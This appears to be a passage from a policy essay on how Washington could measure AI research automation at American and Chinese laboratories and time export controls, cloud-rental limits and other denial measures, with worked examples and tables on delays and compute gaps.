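Federal proposals would go further. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic asked Congress in June 2026 for binding safety rules, with penalties tied to a company's global revenue. Amodei later proposed a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which a regulator could enforce only by measuring the pace of research inside laboratories. The government could then use the same measurements for export controls.

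Testing agreements already give the government some access. CAISI's predecessor signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 to test their models before and after release. In written answers to a House committee, Anthropic (2025) urged Congress to authorise CAISI permanently and to have it develop evaluations for both American and foreign models. But testing a model, even before its release, can't show how many copies of it a laboratory runs or what those copies work on.

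Congress could subpoena internal records, but it has been slow to compel AI companies to answer questions on other subjects. After security incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, the technology site TNW counted one request for a committee briefing, two Senate letters and three House letters, but no hearing and no subpoena. Every fact Congress was asking about had come from the companies' own blog posts. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office complained that Anthropic had been unwilling to provide information members requested. Even a successful subpoena would produce only existing records, whereas a trigger needs comparable figures at regular intervals.

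### Figures that laboratories could report

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), argues that laboratories are best placed to monitor how far AI has automated their research. It expects outsiders' inferences from indirect signs to be "far less reliable". But a company that reports alone may help its competitors or attract regulation, so the report suggests industry-wide commitments or information-sharing agreements arranged by government.

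*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, by Chan and colleagues, gives the most detailed list of what laboratories could report. It proposes 14 metrics and rates how feasible each would be to collect and how sensitive the results would be. The table shows six that would reveal how a laboratory uses AI.

| Metric | What the company would record | Feasibility | Sensitivity | Who would report or estimate it |
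|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital's share of research spending | Computing costs as a percentage of all research and development spending | High | Moderate | Companies, confidentially to government |
| Distribution of compute | Computing power used for training, experiments, internal AI work and customers | Moderate to high | High | Companies, confidentially to government; outsiders could estimate it |
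| Researchers' time | Hours spent on each activity, sorted by software | Moderate | Low to moderate | Companies, with tools from outside groups |
| AI's part in major decisions | Staff answers when approving, for example, a training run | Low to moderate | High | Companies, confidentially to government |
| AI permissions | Actions that AI may take with and without human approval | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Companies |
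| Research staff | Numbers and seniority by team, and the spread of performance | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Companies; outsiders could estimate numbers |

These are recommendations, so no company has to report the figures. The proposed government system could publish only industry-wide totals to protect trade secrets. That would suit general oversight better than a trigger. If one of four equally large companies doubled its use of AI researchers and the others changed nothing, the total would rise by only 25%, even if that company led the world.

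Capital's share of research spending is a convenient measure because companies already track research costs for budgets and tax. A laboratory that spends $3 billion a year on research computing and $1 billion on staff and everything else has a capital share of 75%. If AI takes over more work and computing costs rise to $9 billion, the share reaches 90%. But if chip prices doubled, the share would rise from 75% to 86% without any automation. A larger training run might also raise it. Like AI's share of code, capital's share rises more slowly as it nears 100%, so a government would learn more from the ratio of computing costs to other costs, which triples from 3 to 9 when computing costs rise to $9 billion.

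Records of researchers' time would help separate these causes. Chan and colleagues suggest software that monitors a researcher's screen and sorts the work into activities such as writing code, designing experiments and checking AI output. If computing costs rose while researchers moved from writing code to directing and reviewing AI, automation would be a more likely cause than chip prices. The records would not include thinking done away from the screen, and employees might object to the monitoring.

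How a laboratory divides its compute comes closest to what a trigger needs. If a laboratory uses a growing share of its chips to run AI agents for its own staff rather than for customers, it is probably automating more of its research. This is also among the figures a company would most want to keep secret, because it shows rivals how many chips the company has and how productively it uses them. In 2024, many leading companies stopped disclosing even how much compute they used for pretraining.

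Most of these metrics record automation that has already happened, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. The metrics may also barely change at the most important moment, when AI takes over the last task that holds back all the others.

A threshold also needs an exact definition of automation. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners reconsider their assumptions if AI substantially automates more than 50% of AI research. An official could argue from Anthropic's share of merged code that AI passed this threshold long ago, from OpenAI's success rate on delegated tasks that it is close, or from METR's findings about the most important parts of model training that it is far off.

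### What allied governments can get

A recent British request tested how much an ally can learn. On 27 November 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the full version of METR's assessment, from which the company had removed most of the key evidence. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December headed *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White wrote that the missing material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, but accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

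Byrne (2026) replied the same day that a reason not to publish the material did not justify withholding it from a committee that would hold it in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December. This is a strong reply to White's argument, since a confidential copy need not reach any competitor. Anthropic could still doubt that a parliamentary committee would keep the material confidential as well as METR's few assessors did.

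The British government has a channel separate from Byrne's parliamentary committee. White pointed to Anthropic's work with the AI Security Institute on the safety and security of the company's models. The institute can learn a good deal from testing, but it too needs the company's consent to get evidence about internal research.

The European Union has more legal power because American companies want to sell there. Its AI Act requires some disclosure of computing power for the models it covers, as Chan and colleagues mention. The accompanying code of practice asks signatories to report on the risks of their most capable models to the EU's AI Office. These duties mainly concern models put on the European market, so they may not cover a model that an American laboratory kept for its own research.

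If Washington cited redacted evidence to justify denial, an ally would be in roughly the same position as Byrne's committee. The ally would have to trust METR, Anthropic or Washington before asking its own companies to give up sales.

### What satellites show in China

Washington can learn much more about the number of AI chips in China than about their use. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), from Epoch AI, shows how analysts can learn about chip numbers from commercial satellite images. Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has many nearly identical three-storey buildings. Those in its northern zone have few cooling towers, which suggests that they don't hold powerful AI chips. Modern AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power for their size as the industry average, and so need more cooling.

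Four buildings elsewhere on the campus have dense cooling equipment. Cottier and Bye used the type, size and number of cooling units to estimate how much heat each building could remove, and from that how much computing equipment it could power. The total was 286 megawatts. They then estimated which chips Huawei had sold about four months before each building opened and assumed that those chips filled that building's racks.

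Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses small visual clues to date the expansion, such as the coloured traces a moving fan leaves in a satellite image. The figures below give computing power as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips.

| Date | Main evidence | Estimated computing power in operation |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Moving fans at one building | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | Moving fans and parked cars at another | 41,000 |
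| August 2026 | Moving fans at a third | 81,000 |
| December 2026 (forecast) | Local government notice that a fourth was complete | 104,000 |
| February 2028 (forecast) | A fifth building under construction | 141,000 |

Horinger is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China, yet it has about 7% of the computing power of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The 90% confidence interval for Horinger's current computing power is 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents. The upper end matches Epoch's central forecast for the campus in early 2028, so the images can't show the campus's progress to within a year. But even the upper end is only about an eighth of Colossus 2's computing power, so the estimate does rule out equality between the two sites.

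Chip sales provide a check on the satellite estimates. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) multiply the number of chips each company makes by the chips' performance, and get a result for Huawei in line with the 4% of Nvidia's output that Anthropic cites. An undiscovered campus could hold only chips that Huawei had made or that China had bought, smuggled or stockpiled. That total limits how much computing power Beijing could hide inside the country, though it is less useful for estimating what any single laboratory has.

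China's rented computing power is harder to count, and satellite images of China can't reveal it. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* argues that researchers have a reasonable idea of the physical chips China has, but don't know how much computing power it rents. If cloud companies keep track, they don't appear to tell the public or the U.S. government. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, estimated the amount as equivalent to 1 million H100 chips in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about 12 times Epoch's estimate for Horinger.

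ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington needs a rule requiring cloud providers to identify their customers. Such a rule could give the government better information than satellites do, because a cloud company can at least see who rents its chips and for how long. The government would lose some of this information if it denied Chinese laboratories access to American data centres. The laboratories might have less computing power, but more of their work would move to places where American law gives the government no access to the records.

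### Why counting chips does not show how China uses them

Cottier and Bye think that Horinger probably serves many users. Huawei's documents mention servers for training and running large models. This supports the view that much of the campus does AI work, but it doesn't show what kind. Heat doesn't show this either, because chips give it off whether they are answering customers' questions, training a model or running an AI researcher.

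Suppose a laboratory has the equivalent of 80,000 H100 chips and raises the share running AI researchers from 10% to 40% by giving fewer chips to customers. The computing power behind those researchers quadruples, but the number of buildings, cooling towers and chips stays the same. Analysts might notice that the laboratory is serving fewer customers, but it could have lost them for other reasons.

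Statements and leaks can reveal some of what laboratories are doing. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang, discussed the company's computing infrastructure and Huawei's AI systems in unusual detail. It also considers a claim by Meituan, a Chinese company, that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Analysts can compare such hardware claims with chip sales and technical papers. If a Chinese laboratory said that AI now did half of its research, analysts would first have to find out what it meant by half, and they would have much less evidence to compare the claim with.

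Beijing also has reasons to conceal its progress. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, by Barath Harithas of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes how a Chinese planner might think. Hiding weaknesses would keep the United States from learning which controls hurt most, and hiding strengths would let China develop a capability fully before the United States reacts. China might place large computing clusters in aluminium smelters or near hydroelectric dams, where their power use would attract little notice. Harithas warns that Washington may not discover major Chinese advances until one to two years later.

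This argument is about what Beijing would gain, and it includes little direct evidence of what Beijing has done. Horinger is evidence against concealment, since construction there began after an official ceremony and the local government announced the completion of a building. But analysts know most about the sites that China hasn't hidden. Even a one-year delay in detection would be longer than most estimates of the American lead, so Washington could believe it was ahead after it had fallen behind.

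*America's Superintelligence Project (2025)* asserts that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated all American frontier laboratories. Its summary states this as a judgement, which outsiders can't check. If it is right, Anthropic's redactions may keep evidence of research automation from British legislators but not from Beijing.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a better-known proposal than a denial trigger, depends even more on this visibility. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how, under MAIM, states would deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any project that came too close. Sabotage could start with cyberattacks and, at the extreme, include strikes on data centres.

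A threat to deny rivals advanced AI needs a red line. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) draw it at "fully autonomous AI research and development", not research that AI merely assists. They chose it because it is the most plausible way for one state to leap far ahead, and because people might lose control of the result. Each state must therefore be able to tell when a rival's AI has moved from helping researchers to replacing them.

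In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states could detect a rival's progress in automating AI research. Chips and data centres are the easiest things to watch, but better algorithms can matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 even though they were already following China's AI industry. Progress could also come faster than intelligence agencies can interpret it, and at many laboratories at once. Spying closely enough to detect a breakthrough might also look to the rival like an attempt to steal it.

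False alarms and missed warnings could both be dangerous. In Arnold's example of a false alarm, Washington sees China stockpiling advanced chips and prepares to attack, but Beijing is only planning a national cloud service. In the opposite case, American agencies miss a new model architecture and China reaches superintelligence first. A government that fears missing a warning will be tempted to act on weak evidence. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also calls the proposed red lines unclear and unmonitorable, and the Modern War Institute at West Point questions whether great powers could recognise the critical threshold in advance.

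Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposal. They also think states would have time to respond, because most projections put the path from fully automated research to superintelligence at months to years. And a threat can deter without a precise red line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. In time, states could also inspect data centres and use technology that verifies the location of chips.

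An unclear threat may make a rival more cautious, but it doesn't resolve Arnold's question, because the state that made the threat still has to decide whether the rival has crossed the line. The point about time holds only if the state notices early. If Harithas is right about a delay of one to two years, a year-long acceleration could be over before Washington knew it had begun. Inspections would address the problem directly, but they require a rival's cooperation or enough pressure to obtain it.

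A government can accept more uncertainty when denying a rival advanced AI than when sabotaging its projects. It can lift a mistaken export ban, though it would lose sales and goodwill, whereas a mistaken strike on a data centre could start a war. But a denial trigger would probably have to fire earlier, while people still did some of the research, and partial automation is harder to recognise from outside than a laboratory that needs no researchers.

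### Reasons to overstate and understate

Chan and colleagues expect laboratories to share strong test results voluntarily, for marketing and recruitment, and to leave out some weak ones. They also warn that companies might understate automation for fear of government intervention. Individual researchers may also want to play down AI's part in an important decision to get credit for their own judgement.

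A company can face pressure to play down its research acceleration and, within a few months, pressure to advertise it. Anthropic's public risk report in August 2026 played down the acceleration compared with the private version that *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* describes, but in its November filing the company told prospective investors that it had met its threshold. Both statements may be honest, but a government that relied on the company's wording would have got a different impression from each document.

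Chinese companies may exaggerate what they can do with domestic chips to attract customers or official support. Beijing, however, may prefer to understate its progress to avoid tighter controls or sabotage, and Arnold suggests that it could release false information for that purpose. American analysts therefore can't simply discount every Chinese statement, because some of the most important ones may understate China's progress.

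At home, a government could favour figures that companies also have to report for other reasons. A laboratory that inflated its research computing costs would have to make the false figure match its tax return and its suppliers' invoices. Chan and colleagues also suggest that outside organisations collect the data using standard methods. A laboratory could still easily misstate the purpose of each computing job. If it used 30% of its chips to run AI systems that do research and labelled a third of that work "evaluation", it would report 20%, and every invoice would still be correct.

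## Whether denial could be triggered in time

Denial slows a rival only after a delay. A government needs time to decide, write rules and enforce them, and the rival can then keep working for a while with what it already has. A trigger therefore has to fire before AI research reaches the speed that makes denial necessary. How long before depends on which tool the government uses to deny access.

### How long each tool takes to work

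A ban on chip sales works slowly because installed chips keep running. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that Nvidia has software to show which country some of its newest chips are in but cannot use it to switch a chip off. Old chips also stay useful for years. Feith said in testimony published by the Hudson Institute that Huawei's latest chip still lags behind Nvidia's H100, which dates from 2022.

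In a hypothetical example, a rival has 100 units of computing power and plans to add 100 this year and 200 next year, importing half of each year's addition. If its supplier stops all sales, the rival has 150 units after one year instead of 200, a shortfall of 25%. After two years it has 250 instead of 400, a shortfall of 38%.

Stockpiles and smuggling reduce the shortfall further. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that licences would let Chinese companies buy almost a million H200 chips, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories would make in 2026. They expect Beijing to use the imports as a stopgap while its own production grows. But in September, Stan (2026) reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the licensed chips were still not reaching China. At that point, smuggled chips reduced the shortfall more than legal stockpiles did.

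Controls on chipmaking machines take even longer. The United States has worked with the Netherlands and Japan to restrict China's access to them since 2022, according to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*. It needs their help because only 41% of the industry's value added comes from the United States. The effect is still growing four years later. Feith says Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. American Action Forum also notes that Western export controls during the Cold War delayed rivals in obtaining technology but did not stop them.

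Cutting off rented computing power is much faster. Cloud companies already meter each customer's use, and Tang and Tran note that these companies can in principle revoke access in real time. Customers also can't stockpile rented computing time.

A government can withhold a finished model almost as quickly. American Action Forum attributes the June 2026 controls on Anthropic's latest models to the models' cyber capabilities and a reported way around their safeguards. The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (2026) described the controls in July as brief. Even when a model is withheld, a rival keeps whatever it has already learned from it by distillation.

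Security work has to start earliest, because nobody can take back a stolen file. A laboratory has to vet its staff, redesign its networks and limit who can copy a model before a thief gets in. We have little direct evidence of how long this takes, but the two decades of failure to stop Chinese hacking that Feith describes suggest that a few months would not be enough. Washington has also given up a possible legal tool. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the November 2026 rule on rented computing removed the export-control category for model weights that the Biden administration had created in January 2025. The government had never enforced that category, but officials who wanted to require licenses for exporting weights would now have to write a new rule.

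The delays in this table are rough judgements from this evidence, and they exclude the time a government takes to decide.

| Tool | Approximate delay | What the rival keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding a finished model | Days | Anything it has already distilled or stolen |
| Cutting off rented computing | Days technically, about three months under the November rule | Its own chips |
| Stopping chip sales | One to two years | Installed, stockpiled and smuggled chips |
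| Stopping sales of chipmaking machines | Several years | Installed machines and its own replacements |
| Securing weights and secrets | Probably years | Anything it has already stolen |

Deciding to use a denial tool can take as long as the tool takes to work. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would replace the Biden administration's worldwide chip rules, but it did not formally rescind them until November 2026, 18 months later. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants advised a simulated national security adviser during an AI crisis. Their advice depended heavily on how much time they thought was left, and the more aggressive responses required bypassing normal government processes.

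### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose denial must take effect by the time the overall speedup reaches 4, the speedup doubles every year, and denial takes 18 months to slow the rival. The trigger then has to fire at:

critical speedup / 2^(delay / doubling time) = 4 / 2^1.5 ≈ 1.4

If a government waits until the speedup is 4 to trigger denial, the speedup will be about 11 when denial takes effect. The table shows the results for other delays.

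| Delay | Speedup when denial takes effect, if the trigger fires at 4 | Speedup at which the trigger has to fire |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.8 | 3.4 |
| 6 months | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| 12 months | 8 | 2 |
| 18 months | 11.3 | 1.4 |
| 24 months | 16 | 1 |

With a two-year delay, the trigger has to fire at a speedup of 1, before AI has sped up research at all. The same is true of a one-year delay if the speedup doubles every six months. No measurement of acceleration can give enough warning in these cases, so the government has to act on a forecast or general caution.

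Even a threshold of 1.4 is hard to use with current measurements. METR's main estimate of Anthropic's acceleration was 1.9, but estimates from other reasonable analyses ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. If 1.9 is right, the trigger in this example should have fired about five months earlier. If 1.1 is right, the government still has about four months before the threshold is reached. If the speedup doubles every year, it takes 17 months to rise from 1.1 to 2.9, so the uncertainty is about as long as the delay the threshold is supposed to cover.

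Measurements also lag behind events. In the example, the speedup takes six months to rise from 1 to 1.4, but the average over the preceding year is then only about 1.1. An analyst who needs a year of data for a reliable estimate would see almost no speedup when the trigger should fire.

Shortening the delay may therefore help more than improving the measurement. If Washington cut the delay from 18 months to six, the threshold would rise from 1.4 to 2.8, and officials would have another year to gather evidence.

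### The November 2026 rule

The Commerce Department's restrictions on rented computing are a recent act of denial. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows it will provide significant computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. It also requires licences for most exports of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on.

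"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's operations per second multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. That equals about 760 H100 chips, less than 1% of Epoch AI's August estimate for Huawei's Horinger campus. A low limit makes evasion harder. Members of Tang and Tran's working group had warned that if a customer could split a job across ten clusters, regulators might have to set their threshold ten times lower. The rule also counts data centres as one if their operators link them to share work.

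Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The bureau will decide applications case by case, so the rule could in practice be anything from a near-total ban to a system of permits. Online shops and social media companies may keep renting chips for recommendation systems.

The rule's summary and opening statement of reasons do not mention research automation. They justify the rule on the grounds that China could use rented chips to train and run models that help it develop weapons, conduct cyber-espionage and disruption, steal algorithms and spread disinformation. The text refers throughout to "Super Intelligence", but only because an executive order made this the government's term for AI in general. The bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026),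 gave the purpose as stopping companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing controls. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying that it closed a loophole and would help protect America's lead.

*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal over Nvidia and Megaspeed. The dates could wrongly suggest that it was a response to Anthropic, which told investors on 10 November that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, five days before the bureau announced the rule. The scandal probably hastened the rule more than it inspired it, because The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access* described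 an earlier stage of drafting, and its later *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* called the rule long-awaited. The case at least shows that political pressure can get a finished draft published within days, which has not been shown for a research measure.

### What tighter controls would do to the compute gap

On 2 December 2026, Rhodium Group published two scenarios for American controls. They compare the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese companies, including what they rent abroad. In the first, Trump makes deals with Beijing and lets Chinese companies rent American chips through the large American cloud providers. In the second, the administration and Congress enforce the limits on rented computing, stop smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences.

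| Scenario | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if China's chip production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser, deal-based controls | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Tighter, enforced controls | 12 times, up from 6 | 17 times | 5 times |

The results depend mainly on how many chips China makes, how much computing it can rent, how many chips it smuggles in and what happens to the H200 licences. Tighter controls could double the gap as early as 2027, mostly because two of the three measures stop China from using chips located abroad or smuggling in more. By 2030, Chinese production affects the gap as much as American policy does.

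The table can also be used to test Huang's argument that controls speed up China's chip industry. If we assume in Huang's favour that tight controls are the sole cause of fast growth in Chinese production, the fair comparison is between tight controls with fast growth and loose controls with slow growth. Both give a fivefold gap in 2030, so tighter controls would leave the United States no worse off in relative computing power by then and much further ahead in 2027, though it would have lost sales in the meantime.

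Timing matters most if Chinese production grows quickly, because the gap under tight controls would then fall from 12 times to 5 times in three years. Denial would be far more valuable if the critical period of research automation came in 2027 rather than 2030. A larger gap also matters more once AI does the research, because AI researchers need chips to run too.

Washington can widen the gap by building more data centres, without denying China anything. CSIS describes a strategy that pairs export controls with American industrial policy and partnerships abroad. Rhodium considers a muddled path between its two scenarios most likely, because it expects fear of Chinese retaliation and changing influence in the White House to keep Washington from committing to either.

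### Acting on a false alarm and acting too late

A government that acts on a false alarm loses revenue, though how much depends on what it bans. Ending H200 sales would have cost little in September 2026, when none of the licensed chips were being shipped. Broader controls could cost far more. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* notes that Intel, Broadcom, Qualcomm and Marvell earned more in China than in the United States, and that the chip industry's trade association warned that controls could harm American companies without making the country safer.

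The second drawback is faster Chinese self-reliance. Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction* describes the worry that denial gives Chinese chipmakers a captive home market. But Beijing was pursuing self-reliance before the controls and, according to the Carnegie Endowment, has signalled that it will make customers keep using Huawei products even when they can buy foreign ones. Tang and Tran cite reports that Beijing has approved some imports only if the buyer also purchases a minimum amount of Chinese hardware. They still think each new American condition can shorten the period in which China depends on American technology and Washington has leverage. A false alarm would use up some of that leverage with no benefit.

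Escalation is the least predictable downside of denial. In 2025 Trump banned sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market, while imposing triple-digit tariffs on China. China restricted exports of minerals and magnets that American factories need, and Washington allowed H20 sales again three months later, as The Japan Times (2025) reported. The tariffs were probably a large part of the reason for China's response, so the episode doesn't show what a chip ban alone would provoke, but it does show that the harms of denial can arrive long before the benefits. If denial takes 18 months to work and the government gives up after three months, it will have provoked a confrontation for almost no benefit.

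Acting too late has one large cost, which is that the rival gets through the critical period with computing power and know-how that nobody can take back. A simple rule compares the two errors. Let F be the cost of denial, which the government pays whether or not the alarm is real, and L the loss that timely denial would prevent if it is. Denial is worth its expected cost when the probability p that the alarm is real satisfies:

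p > F / L

If L is ten times F, the government should act at any probability p above 10%, before the evidence is convincing. If L is only one and a half times F, it should wait until p exceeds 67%. People who agree on every measurement can therefore still disagree about the trigger. Someone who expects a self-reinforcing lead thinks L is enormous, while someone who expects AI to spread slowly, as Ding does, thinks it is modest. Better data on research speed would change p but resolve little of the disagreement about L.

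CNAS (2025) avoids the choice by arguing that an advantage in computing power already compounds and that controls hinder China more each year. If that is right, the best time to start was years ago, and L includes losses from every month of waiting.

### How a rival may respond to a known trigger

A rival that knows the threshold will try to stay below it or prepare for denial. If the trigger depends on the rival's own progress, the rival has a reason to hide that progress. If it depends on American progress, hiding doesn't help, but the rival can use public data to estimate how long it has before the threshold is reached.

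A rival with advance warning can use the time to hoard chips. In the earlier example of a rival planning to add 100 units and then 200, a year's warning would let it bring forward the 100 imported units planned for the second year. It would enter the denial period with 300 units instead of 200, or 50% more. Factory capacity and the American cap on H200 sales limit this. Beijing's present restraint in buying American chips is some evidence against hoarding, but a published trigger would give it more reason to stockpile, because waiting would carry a known risk.

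Tang and Tran observe that Chinese companies may prefer owning chips to renting them, because ownership leaves them less exposed to changes in policy. For the same reason, a government that wants to be able to deny them computing power later should prefer that they rent. Current American policy does the opposite, since the November rule restricts rentals while H200 licences remain available. Tang and Tran warn that tighter limits on cloud access can push demand towards hardware and smuggling, which are harder to cut off. The drawback of renting is that the rival can use the chips for research until it loses access.

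The most dangerous response is to strike first, as Bauschard warned. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, written for RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) attribute this danger to the belief that the first state to reach AGI gains an overwhelming and lasting advantage. A trigger based on a self-reinforcing lead would publicly confirm that Washington holds this belief. Frelinger and Mueller propose instead that the United States make its AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack or a rival's breakthrough, so that neither side gains much from moving first. Their proposal draws on ideas that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a response to the proposal for deterrence by sabotage, likewise favours mutual restraint, assurance and resilience over threats of preventive war.

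Beijing would probably not see a trigger as neutral, however carefully it was worded. Qi (2026), in the state-run Global Times article *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, quotes Chinese experts who see both sides of the American debate over slowing AI as attempts to contain China. A secret trigger would make hoarding harder, but allies and companies could not prepare for it, and it could not influence Beijing's behaviour in advance.

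### Comparing designs

A single threshold is the easiest design to write into law and explain to allies, but it is also the most fragile, because the outcome depends on one figure that can be disputed. Anthropic's internal indicator of 1.97, for example, is so close to the threshold of 2 that a small disagreement over measurement could change the result.

Requiring several measures to agree reduces false alarms, but the exact rule makes a large difference. Suppose each of three measures has a 20% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real acceleration, and that their errors are independent.

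| Rule | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of detecting a real acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| One measure alone | 20% | 80% |
| At least two of three | 10% | 90% |
| All three | 1% | 51% |

If the measures' errors are independent, requiring two out of three to show an acceleration gives fewer false alarms and fewer misses than relying on one, while requiring all three would miss about half of real accelerations. But the errors are probably related. For example, staff surveys and code counts from one laboratory can both rise because employees produce a lot of low-value work. Measures that respond at different times also add a delay, because a government has to wait for the second one to change.

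Graduated steps fit the tools better, because each tool has its own delay. In the worked example, a government would start on security and restrictions on chipmaking machines before it saw any speedup, stop chip sales at a speedup of about 1.4, and cut off rented computing at about 3.4. This order also limits the damage from substitution. Stopping sales first pushes the rival towards renting chips, which the government can still cut off later. If rentals stopped first, the rival would be pushed towards buying chips, which it would keep. Early steps can be small enough that a false alarm does little harm. But each step warns the rival about the next, and a government under pressure from exporters may find a reason to stop halfway.

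A trigger based on forecasts can act before any threshold is crossed, as the longer delays require, but it depends on predicting the growth rate correctly. If officials trigger denial at a speedup of 1.4 because they expect the speedup to double every 12 months, and it actually doubles every nine, denial takes effect at 5.7 instead of 4. If it doubles every 18 months, denial takes effect at 2.8, burdening the government nine months earlier than necessary. Forecasters would also face pressure from everyone with money or policy at stake, and nobody could prove them wrong until the time for action had passed.

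A government could combine these designs, using forecasts for the slow tools, where it has no alternative, and two-out-of-three agreement for the fast ones, where waiting for better evidence is less risky.

### RAND's case for keeping options open

RAND has proposed a strategy called "Freedom of Action", which Clark (2026), an Anthropic co-founder, summarises in his newsletter, *Import AI 473*. RAND argues that because nobody knows how the transition to superintelligence will go, the United States should spend money now so that it can choose its course later. RAND recommends developing ways to monitor AI and computing power at home and abroad, building technology to verify possible agreements, and writing "break-glass" plans for crises.

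The RAND paper compares seven strategies, including American dominance, joint development with China and a global halt. It uses "denial" for strategies that stop AI development itself. Withholding technology from a rival is closer to its "dominance" strategy, in which the United States leads and suppresses others. The value of a trigger depends on two of the paper's five main uncertainties: whether any country can gain a decisive advantage, and whether technology controls can suppress a rival's programme. If the answer to either is no, even a perfectly timed trigger would achieve little.

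RAND's earlier *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) compared six possible strategies and similarly proposed starting with "no-regret steps", which make sense whichever strategy the country later chooses. Better laboratory security is a plausible example, since it protects any lead and guards against criminals even if there is no lead.

The strategy's weakness is that some options expire during the wait for evidence. Once a chip is sold, it can no longer be withheld. Denial also has little value if it takes 18 months to carry out. Freedom of Action therefore supports preparations that shorten the delay, such as drafting rules in advance, requiring cloud companies to identify their customers and tracking where chips are. Several bills before Congress would do some of this. The Chip Security Act would require stronger tracking of advanced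 chips, according to American Action Forum.

### Throttling as a bargaining threat

The United States can also offer to forgo denial in exchange for an agreement with China. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that China will never accept an agreement to slow AI development if it locks China into second place. They conclude that Washington should be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI progress, and use that threat to get a deal under which both countries slow down.

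The trigger would then be Beijing refusing to negotiate or breaking the agreement, so nobody would have to decide whether the speedup was 1.4 or 1.9 before Washington carried out the threat. A credible threat can also influence Beijing at once, even if throttling would take 18 months to work. The delay still weakens the threat, because Beijing might refuse and hope to finish the critical research first. Both sides would also need some way to check that the other had really slowed down, which brings back the problem of seeing inside laboratories.

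Washington has to threaten to withhold something Beijing wants. Threatening to withhold H200 chips gives it little leverage while China limits its own imports of them, but China would find rented computing power and chipmaking machines harder to replace. Immediate, total denial would leave Washington with less to offer, though it could still promise to restore access.

Politics is a larger obstacle. Forlini (2026), in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown*, reported in September that Trump and Xi seemed uninterested in slowing AI and perhaps hostile to the idea. According to Stan, an earlier round of AI talks in May ended with nothing signed. The Center for American Progress is more hopeful, arguing that an agreement requires mutual self-interest, not mutual trust. That is true of many arms-control agreements, but each government would first have to believe that an unrestrained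 race was worse for it than a draw.

The November rule could give Washington something to bargain with, whether or not officials intended it. They issued it days before Trump left to meet Xi in Shenzhen. The bureau decides licences case by case, so it could approve or refuse them depending on how talks go. Existing data centres need their licences by mid-February, so Beijing will soon learn how strictly Washington means to apply the rule.
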